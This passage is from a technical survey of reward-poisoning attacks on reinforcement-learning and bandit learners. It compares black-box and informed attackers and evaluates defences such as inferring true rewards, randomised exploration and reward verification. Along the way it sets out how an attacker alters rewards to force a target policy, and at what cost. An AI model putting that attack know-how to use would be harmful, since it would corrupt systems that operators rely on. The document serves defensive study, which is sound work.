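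There doesn't seem to be a comparable result for linear bandits or linear MDPs. The $T^{1/4}$ factor, the largest gap in growth rate in the table, could therefore come from the two-stage design that Wang and colleagues and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues chose, rather than being unavoidable without inside knowledge.

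## What the small gap means for defence

Keeping a learner's environment and algorithm secret may offer some protection, because black-box attackers usually have to change rewards more than white-box attackers do. But security engineers distrust defences that depend on a secret design, since a leaked design is hard to replace. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, which is easy to replace.

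### What an operator can keep secret

Keeping the environment secret is a weak defence. An attacker in the data pipeline sees each genuine reward before altering it, so they learn more about the environment with every training run. The operator can't replace the environment after a leak either, just as a shop can't swap its customers for new ones. Even before a leak, secrecy gives little protection in an ordinary MDP with unbounded rewards. In the three-step example, an attacker who knew only the range of the average rewards had to change them by at most 0.02 per step, compared with 0.002 for the informed attacker.

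Secrecy should help more when actions share features, because the attacker then needs accurate estimates. However, the known black-box attacks still succeed in that setting, with a total change to the rewards of $o(T)$. Secrecy is unnecessary in the environments that Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call intrinsically robust, because their features protect a suitable learner even from informed attackers.

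Hiding which algorithm the learner uses is slightly more useful. An attacker who knows that a bandit learner uses UCB can succeed with a total change to the rewards of order $\sqrt{\log T}$ instead of $\log T$. But an attacker has only a few standard algorithms to guess from, and every engineer on the project knows which one is running.

Keeping the learner's internal state secret helps the defender much more. In the row of five cells that Zhang and colleagues studied, an attacker who could read the Q-table needed about 30 rounds, while the fixed attack needed more than 9,000. A deep learner's state also resembles a key, because it depends on random starting weights and random samples of past experience, which the operator can redraw for every run. A plain Q-table offers less protection, since an attacker who knows the update rule can recompute it from the actions and rewards. Restricting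 access to the learner's memory and random seeds is standard good practice and takes almost no effort, but it only slows an attacker down, because a large fixed penalty works without any view of the learner's state.

### Using the attacker's thrift against it

Another approach is to assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the environment. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, study an attacker who uses this knowledge to change the rewards as little as possible. These minimal changes leave a pattern in the poisoned rewards, which the learner can use to work out what the true rewards might have been.

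The attacker poisons the whole reward function once, before an offline learner trains on it. Changing the reward for a target action therefore costs no more than changing any other. Let $\bar R$ be the true rewards and $\hat R$ the poisoned ones. The attacker chooses

$$\hat R=\arg\min_R\|R-\bar R\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho_R^{\pi^\dagger}\ge\rho_R^{\pi}+\epsilon^\dagger\ \text{ for all }\pi\neq\pi^\dagger$$

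where $\rho$ is the average score per step and $\epsilon^\dagger$ is the attack margin. The learner sees only $\hat R$ and the transition probabilities. It looks for the policy with the best guaranteed score over all the true rewards that could have led to $\hat R$:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_R\ \rho_R^{\pi}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat R\text{ is the attacker's solution for }R$$

To solve this, the learner first finds the target policy, which is simply the best policy under $\hat R$. It then looks at the target's neighbours. A thrifty attacker stops as soon as the target leads every neighbour by $\epsilon^\dagger$, so the suspicious neighbours are the ones exactly $\epsilon^\dagger$ behind. Let $\Theta$ be the set of state-action pairs that define them, and let $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ be the share of its time that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. The possible true rewards are then exactly

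$$R=\hat R+\sum_{(s,a)\in\Theta}\alpha_{s,a}\left(\psi^{\pi^\dagger_{s,a}}-\psi^{\pi^\dagger}\right),\qquad \alpha_{s,a}\ge0$$

Each $\alpha$ measures how far the attacker moved the rewards against one neighbour. The learner doesn't know these numbers, and they could be arbitrarily large, so it considers only policies whose true score would not fall if any $\alpha$ were larger. The worst case for such a policy is that every $\alpha$ is zero, so its true score is at least its score under the poisoned rewards. The learner solves a linear program to find the policy with the highest poisoned score among them.

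In the two-state example with $\epsilon^\dagger=0.05$, the attacker moves the target action's reward from 0.4 to 0.75 and the other's from 1 to 0.65. The learner can tell that the attacker may have moved the two rewards by equal amounts in opposite directions, but it can't tell how large the change was. Its safest policy is to choose each action half the time, which scores 0.7 under both the poisoned and the true rewards. Under the true rewards, the target policy scores 0.4 and the best policy scores 1.

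Banihashem and colleagues also bound the loss compared with the best policy. When actions don't affect which states come next, as in this example, the defence loses at most

$$\max\left\{\hat\Delta,\ \tfrac12\left(\Delta^{\pi^\dagger}+\epsilon^\dagger\right)+\hat\Delta-\epsilon^\dagger\right\}$$

where $\Delta^{\pi^\dagger}$ is the true loss from following the target policy and $\hat\Delta$ is how far the defence trails the target under the poisoned rewards. Here that gives 0.325, and the actual loss is 0.3. The factor of one half rises towards 1 as actions have more influence on the states visited. If that influence is too strong, a condition in the theorem can fail, and the defence may then do worse than the target policy by any amount.

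### When the defender doesn't know the margin

A real defender wouldn't know the margin $\epsilon^\dagger$, but can set an upper limit on it, $\epsilon_D$. If the limit is high enough and someone has poisoned the rewards, the defence works as well as if the defender knew the margin, because the defender can infer it from the target policy's smallest lead over any neighbouring policy. If the limit is too low, the defender finds nothing suspicious and follows the target policy.

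A high limit causes false alarms. Suppose nobody has tampered with the rewards, and the better action in the two-state example earns 1 while the other earns 0.4. The best policy leads each neighbour by 0.3. A defender with a limit of 0.3 or more would mistake this lead for an attack, choose each action half the time and score 0.7 instead of 1.

In a chain of four states with $\epsilon^\dagger=0.1$ and $\epsilon_D=0.2$, the target policy scored −0.42 under the true rewards, the defence's policy 0.03 and the best policy 0.34. Banihashem and colleagues also tested a navigation task with nine states and a grid world with 18. In both, the defence clearly improved on the target policy whenever $\epsilon_D$ was at least as large as the attack margin.

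### An attacker who overshoots

Black-box attackers usually penalise more than necessary, so they don't leave the pattern this defence relies on.

A uniform excess does the defender little harm. Suppose an attacker in the two-state example leaves the target action's reward at 0.4 and subtracts 0.95 from the other action's reward in both states, as U2 did after 10,000 visits. The target policy then leads both neighbouring policies by 0.175. The defender mistakes this lead for the attack margin, but still mixes the two actions and scores 0.7. The defender does, however, need a limit of at least 0.175, even though the informed attacker's margin was only 0.05.

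Unequal excesses are a bigger problem, and estimates from noisy data will rarely be off by the same amount in every state. If the penalty is 0.95 in one state and 1 in the other, the leads are 0.175 and 0.2. Only the first neighbour looks suspicious, so the learner mixes actions in one state and follows the target in the other, and its true score is 0.55. With 20 equally common states and a different penalty in each, it would mix actions in only one state and score 0.415, hardly better than the target policy.

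The learner could treat leads as equal if they are within some tolerance of each other. A tolerance of 0.1 would restore the score of 0.7 in the two-state case. Banihashem and colleagues ran a similar test, adding random noise to the rewards after the attack. The defence still beat the target policy but lost much of its advantage, because it missed some of the poisoned actions. Raising the tolerance from 0.0001 to 0.1 helped but risked a lower score when there was no noise. Their noise was random, though, while a black-box attacker always errs towards a harsher penalty.

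The guarantee on the true score also depends on the attacker changing rewards no more than necessary. If the attacker only lowers rewards, the guarantee holds even without this restraint, since every policy then earns at least as much under the true rewards. It can fail if the attacker also raises them. Suppose the true rewards are 0.4 for the target action and 0.5 for the other, and an attacker who knows neither sets them to 1 and 0. The defence mixes the actions equally and guarantees a score of at least 0.5, but the true score is 0.45.

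The journal version of *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) considers a defender who doesn't know what the attacker is minimising. If the attacker's objective could be anything, the defence has no guarantee, whatever the poisoned rewards look like. If the objective belongs to a standard family of distance measures, the defence has a guarantee but is NP-hard to compute. A black-box attacker may not be minimising anything, so the relevant result is the lack of a guarantee.

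So this defence can work better against an attacker who knows the environment than against one who doesn't. But the informed attacker could imitate the uninformed attacker's mistakes by adding a different small amount to each penalty. This would hide most of the pattern and require little extra change to the rewards.

### Learning how to defend

An attacker might also change its margin from one training run to the next. *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) models this as a game of $T$ rounds. In each round the attacker picks a margin and poisons the rewards, while the defender picks one of $D$ settings for its defence. The attacker knows the environment and has an unlimited budget. After each round it sees the defender's setting and policy, and it also knows the probabilities the defender uses to choose.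 It doesn't know the defender's current setting, which the defender draws at random each round.

The defender can treat each setting as an arm of a bandit and use Exp3, the randomised algorithm for changing rewards. Over $T$ rounds with $D$ settings, the defender's total score falls short of the best single setting's by at most order $\sqrt{TD\ln D}$. With ten settings and 10,000 rounds, this is about 480 before constants, or 0.048 per round on a scale from 0 to 1. No defender can improve on the $\sqrt T$ growth rate if the true rewards may change arbitrarily between rounds. If the true rewards come from a fixed distribution, a second algorithm reduces the shortfall to order $T^{1/3}$, $T^{1/4}$ or $\log T$, depending on how gradually the attacker changes its strategy. In three simulated environments, both algorithms did much better than an undefended learner and a fixed defence.

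However, the defender in this game learns the true score of its policy after every round, a trusted signal that the online learners in the attack theorems never get. The guarantee also compares the defender only with the best setting on its list. If every setting assumes an attacker that corrupts rewards only a little, the best one may still do badly against a black-box attacker. An operator could probably reduce this risk by listing settings that tolerate different amounts of corruption.

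McMahan and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the defence. In their model, the victim commits to a policy and the attacker responds with the best attack on it. Finding the best defence is NP-hard in general, but in many cases a polynomial-time algorithm can find the best policy that depends only on the current state. Like their results on attacks, these results mainly concern a victim with a fixed policy, so they have little bearing on reward poisoning.

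Adaptive attackers are also a problem for researchers who certify defences, that is, prove a limit on the damage an attacker can do. Park, Fazel and Dvijotham point out in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* that most certificates assume an attacker who alters part of a dataset before training begins. They study certificates for models that learn continuously from human feedback, which gives the attacker time to watch and adjust.

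### Two ways of counting corruption

Corruption-robust learners don't try to work out what the attacker did. They make sure that a limited amount of corruption causes a limited loss. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a learner in a finite MDP can keep its regret to

$$\tilde O\left(\min\left\{\frac1\Delta,\sqrt T\right\}+C\right)$$

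Here $T$ is the number of episodes, $\Delta$ is the gap in expected reward between the best and second-best policies, and $C$ is the total corruption. Regret is the loss in true rewards. The learner doesn't have to know $C$. It runs several algorithms side by side, each built for a different level of corruption, and uses their results to identify which ones are built for too little corruption.

This bound seems to contradict the attacks. Rangi and colleagues' black-box attack on a single learner uses a total change of about $\sqrt T$ to make any learner with regret of order $\sqrt T$ follow the target policy in almost every episode. If the target is a bad policy, the true loss grows linearly with $T$. Yet if $C$ is about $\sqrt T$, Wei and colleagues guarantee a loss of only about $\sqrt T$.

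Both results are correct, because they count different things. Attack cost includes only the changes that the attacker actually makes. Wei and colleagues measure the corruption in an episode by the largest change to any state-action pair, whether or not the learner visits it. If only rewards change, and the total reward per episode is at most 1, this is

$$c_t=H\max_{s,a}\left|R_t(s,a)-R(s,a)\right|$$

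An attacker who will subtract 0.7 from any non-target reward corrupts every episode by this measure, even when the learner never deviates.

In the three-step example, the informed attacker's cost was at most 7,000 over a million episodes. Dividing the rewards by three to fit the scale used by Wei and colleagues makes the corruption 0.7 in every episode, so $C$ is 700,000. The target policy loses 0.6 per episode, or 600,000 in total. The bound allows a loss at least that large, so it does not rule out the attack.

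The timing of the attack also matters. Wei and colleagues assume the attacker fixes the corrupted rewards for an episode before the learner acts. Chen and colleagues also consider an attacker who sees each action first. This attacker needs to corrupt only the reward for the action taken, so $C$ can shrink to roughly the attack cost, but the regret bound becomes $\tilde O(\sqrt T+C^2)$. When $C$ is $\sqrt T$, this bound is linear in $T$, which is again consistent with the attack.

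Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, compare results for bandits along the same lines, leaving out smaller terms:

| The attacker decides | Learner | Bound on regret | Change needed for linear regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the action | BARBAR, $C$ unknown | $KC+\log^2T$ | Order $T$ |
| After the action | Elimination algorithm, $C$ known | $\sqrt T+C\log T$ | Order $T/\log T$ |
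| After the action | Elimination algorithm, $C$ unknown | $\sqrt T+C\log T+C^2$ | Order $\sqrt T$ |

*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) confirms this split. When the attacker sees the action before attacking, the paper's learners have a regret term proportional to $C$ if they know the budget and to $C^2$ if they don't.

A learner that achieves the bound for known $C$ has to do worse when there is no attack. A poisoned bandit can look just like an honest one whose best arm is the target, so a learner that does well on honest bandits will follow the target under attack. Zuo cites the general result that if a learner's regret without an attack is $\text{Reg}(T)$, an attacker who sees each action can cause linear regret with a budget of the same order.

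A learner that can withstand a budget of $C$ must therefore lose reward of at least order $C$ even when nobody attacks. To withstand a total change of 100,000 over a million rounds, it would have to give up about 100,000 in reward, up to a constant factor.

These results also suggest that hiding which action earned each reward is more useful than hiding the environment or the algorithm. An intruder who sees only the reward values can't selectively penalise non-target actions. For example, the component that carries rewards could keep the action labels encrypted. This suggestion rests only on the comparison of attackers, and the defence would fail if an intruder could infer the action from the size of the reward, as in the two-state example without noise.

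Training might also give learners some resistance. *Can In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies transformers that learn a new task from the rewards in their context, without changing their weights. The aim is to train them to tolerate corrupted rewards in that context, but the original training must be free of poisoning.

### Practical protections

Some defences would exploit what a black-box attacker doesn't know, while others would work whatever the attacker knows. The evidence for them varies:

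| Defence | Evidence | Needs an ignorant attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting an exploration phase | Follows from the design of U2 | Yes |
| Fewer learners per reward channel | Follows from the cost bound of U2 | Yes |
| Enforcing reward bounds | Proved to raise the cost of attacking UCB; clipping with a filter tested in deep reinforcement learning | No |
| Constant random exploration | Proved and tested for bandits | No |
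| Verifying rewards | Proved for bandits | No |

U2's coin-flip rewards should be easy to spot if the operator has any trusted data. In the two-state example, the target action normally earns 0.4 but would earn 0.5 during the exploration phase. A thousand coin flips average 0.5 give or take 0.016, so the change would show up long before a learner finished a million steps. The attacker could make the change less obvious by replaying genuine rewards in random order, which preserves their overall distribution. The operator would then have to notice that good actions no longer earned more than bad ones, which it could do by regularly trying a few actions whose average rewards it had measured separately.

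Limiting how many learners share a reward channel also works against U2, which needs many learners. But neither measure stops the black-box attack on a single learner, which has no exploration phase. Separate channels may still be worthwhile because an intruder has to break into each one.

When reward bounds are enforced, even an informed attacker must change the rewards more to mislead UCB. Rangi and colleagues prove that if the learner accepts only rewards between 0 and 1, then for large enough $t$, UCB pulls every arm at least $\log(t/2)$ times by round $t$, whatever rewards it receives. At a million rounds, this is about 13 pulls. They show that an attacker must then change the rewards by a total of order $\log T$ over $T$ rounds, instead of $\sqrt{\log T}$ without the bounds.

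A black-box attacker can match that order without knowing the rewards or the algorithm by setting every non-target reward to 0, provided the target's average reward is above 0. Bounds therefore remove most of the advantage of knowing that the learner uses UCB, because they make the informed attack require more poisoning. In some MDPs, such as the two-state counterexample, neither kind of attacker can succeed under bounds without also changing target rewards or actions.

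Limiting how much an attacker can change each reward would protect a Q-learner better than limiting the reward itself, because the learner is safe when every change is below a threshold, which Zhang and colleagues found to be 0.0069 in their row of five cells. To enforce this limit, though, the operator would need a second reading of every reward, accurate to within a fraction of that amount, and it might as well train on that reading instead.

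Deep learners have no comparable guarantee, but *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (Tashman and Cherkaoui, 2026) tests a simple defence for a learner that controls a wireless network. The defence clips rewards to a range and filters out statistical anomalies, and the paper reports that the network kept performing well under attack. Such a filter should catch crude penalties more easily than small ones, so it should be more useful against a black-box attacker. It could also discard rare but genuine rewards, and an attacker present from the start could influence what it treats as normal.

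### Exploring for ever

Since low regret is out of reach when the attacker sees each action, Zuo settles for a fixed share of the best possible reward. The learner picks the arm with the highest average most of the time, but always keeps a small constant probability $\rho$ of trying each of the others. For bounded rewards and any attack with a total change of $o(T)$, this earns at least

$$(1-\epsilon)\,T\mu^*-o(T)$$

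with high probability, where $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best arm and $\rho=\epsilon/K$. The learner keeps sampling the penalised arm, so the attacker either pays for ever or runs out of budget. In a second version, the learner chooses arms with probabilities that rise smoothly with their averages, and the guarantee is the same.

Zuo tested both on two arms that pay 1 with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, over 100,000 rounds. The attacker had a budget of 1,000 and changed every 1 from the better arm to a 0. By a rough calculation, the budget lasts 40,000 rounds at $\rho=0.05$, since each pull of the better arm uses an average of 0.5 units of budget. Genuine rewards then need about 27,000 more rounds to bring that arm's average back above 0.2. At $\rho=0.1$, recovery takes about 33,000 rounds in total instead of 67,000, but the learner then wastes rounds on the worse arm twice as often.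 Zuo's simulations showed the same tradeoff.

This defence doesn't depend on any secret, but it does depend on how much the attacker can change the rewards in total. Keeping up the attack for a million rounds at $\rho=0.05$ would take a total change of about 25,000. That is far more than an attack on UCB needs, but an intruder who controls the reward channel may be able to change the rewards by that much.

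### Verifying some of the rewards

A learner can survive an unlimited budget if it has a trusted way to check some rewards, such as a secure channel or an audit. Rangi and colleagues propose a bandit learner that verifies every reward while it explores, then commits to the arm that looks best and ignores all later rewards. Its regret is of order $\sum_i\log T/\Delta_i$, as good as without an attack, where $\Delta_i$ is how far arm $i$ falls below the best arm. The number of checks it needs is of order

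$$\sum_i\frac{\log T}{\Delta_i^2}$$

They also prove that no learner can restore logarithmic regret with a number of checks that grows more slowly than $\log T$.

Knowing the environment, the algorithm or even the schedule of checks doesn't help the attacker, because a verified reward is always genuine. Verification is the only defence here that fully satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle without a limit on the attacker's budget, with the secure channel taking the place of the secret key.

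The number of checks needed depends heavily on the gaps between arms. Ignoring constants, a gap of 0.5 takes about 55 checks over a million rounds, and a gap of 0.01 takes about 138,000. With a fixed budget of $B$ checks and an unlimited attacker, the learner loses at least order $T\sqrt{K/B}$ over $T$ rounds on some $K$-armed bandit. For two arms and 10,000 checks over a million rounds, this is about 14,000, because the checks can't reliably reveal a gap much smaller than 0.014. If each check counts as one unit of lost reward, the checks and the lost reward add up to at least order $T^{2/3}$ on the hardest bandits, or about 10,000 over a million rounds.

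Rangi and colleagues leave MDPs to future work. A learner in an MDP could presumably also verify every reward while exploring and then stop learning, but it would need enough checks for every state and action that might matter. It would also have to start again whenever the environment changed, which would be awkward for a shop whose customers' tastes change every season.

Occasional checks could at least reveal that an attack is under way. If an operator checks one reward in a thousand at random and the attacker alters 10,000 of them, the chance of missing every change is about 1 in 22,000. But against UCB, an attacker who knows the algorithm may alter 11 rewards or fewer, and the same checks would detect the attack only about 1% of the time. Most attacks leave target actions alone, so the operator should concentrate its checks on actions the learner has stopped taking, and on the first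 few rewards from each.
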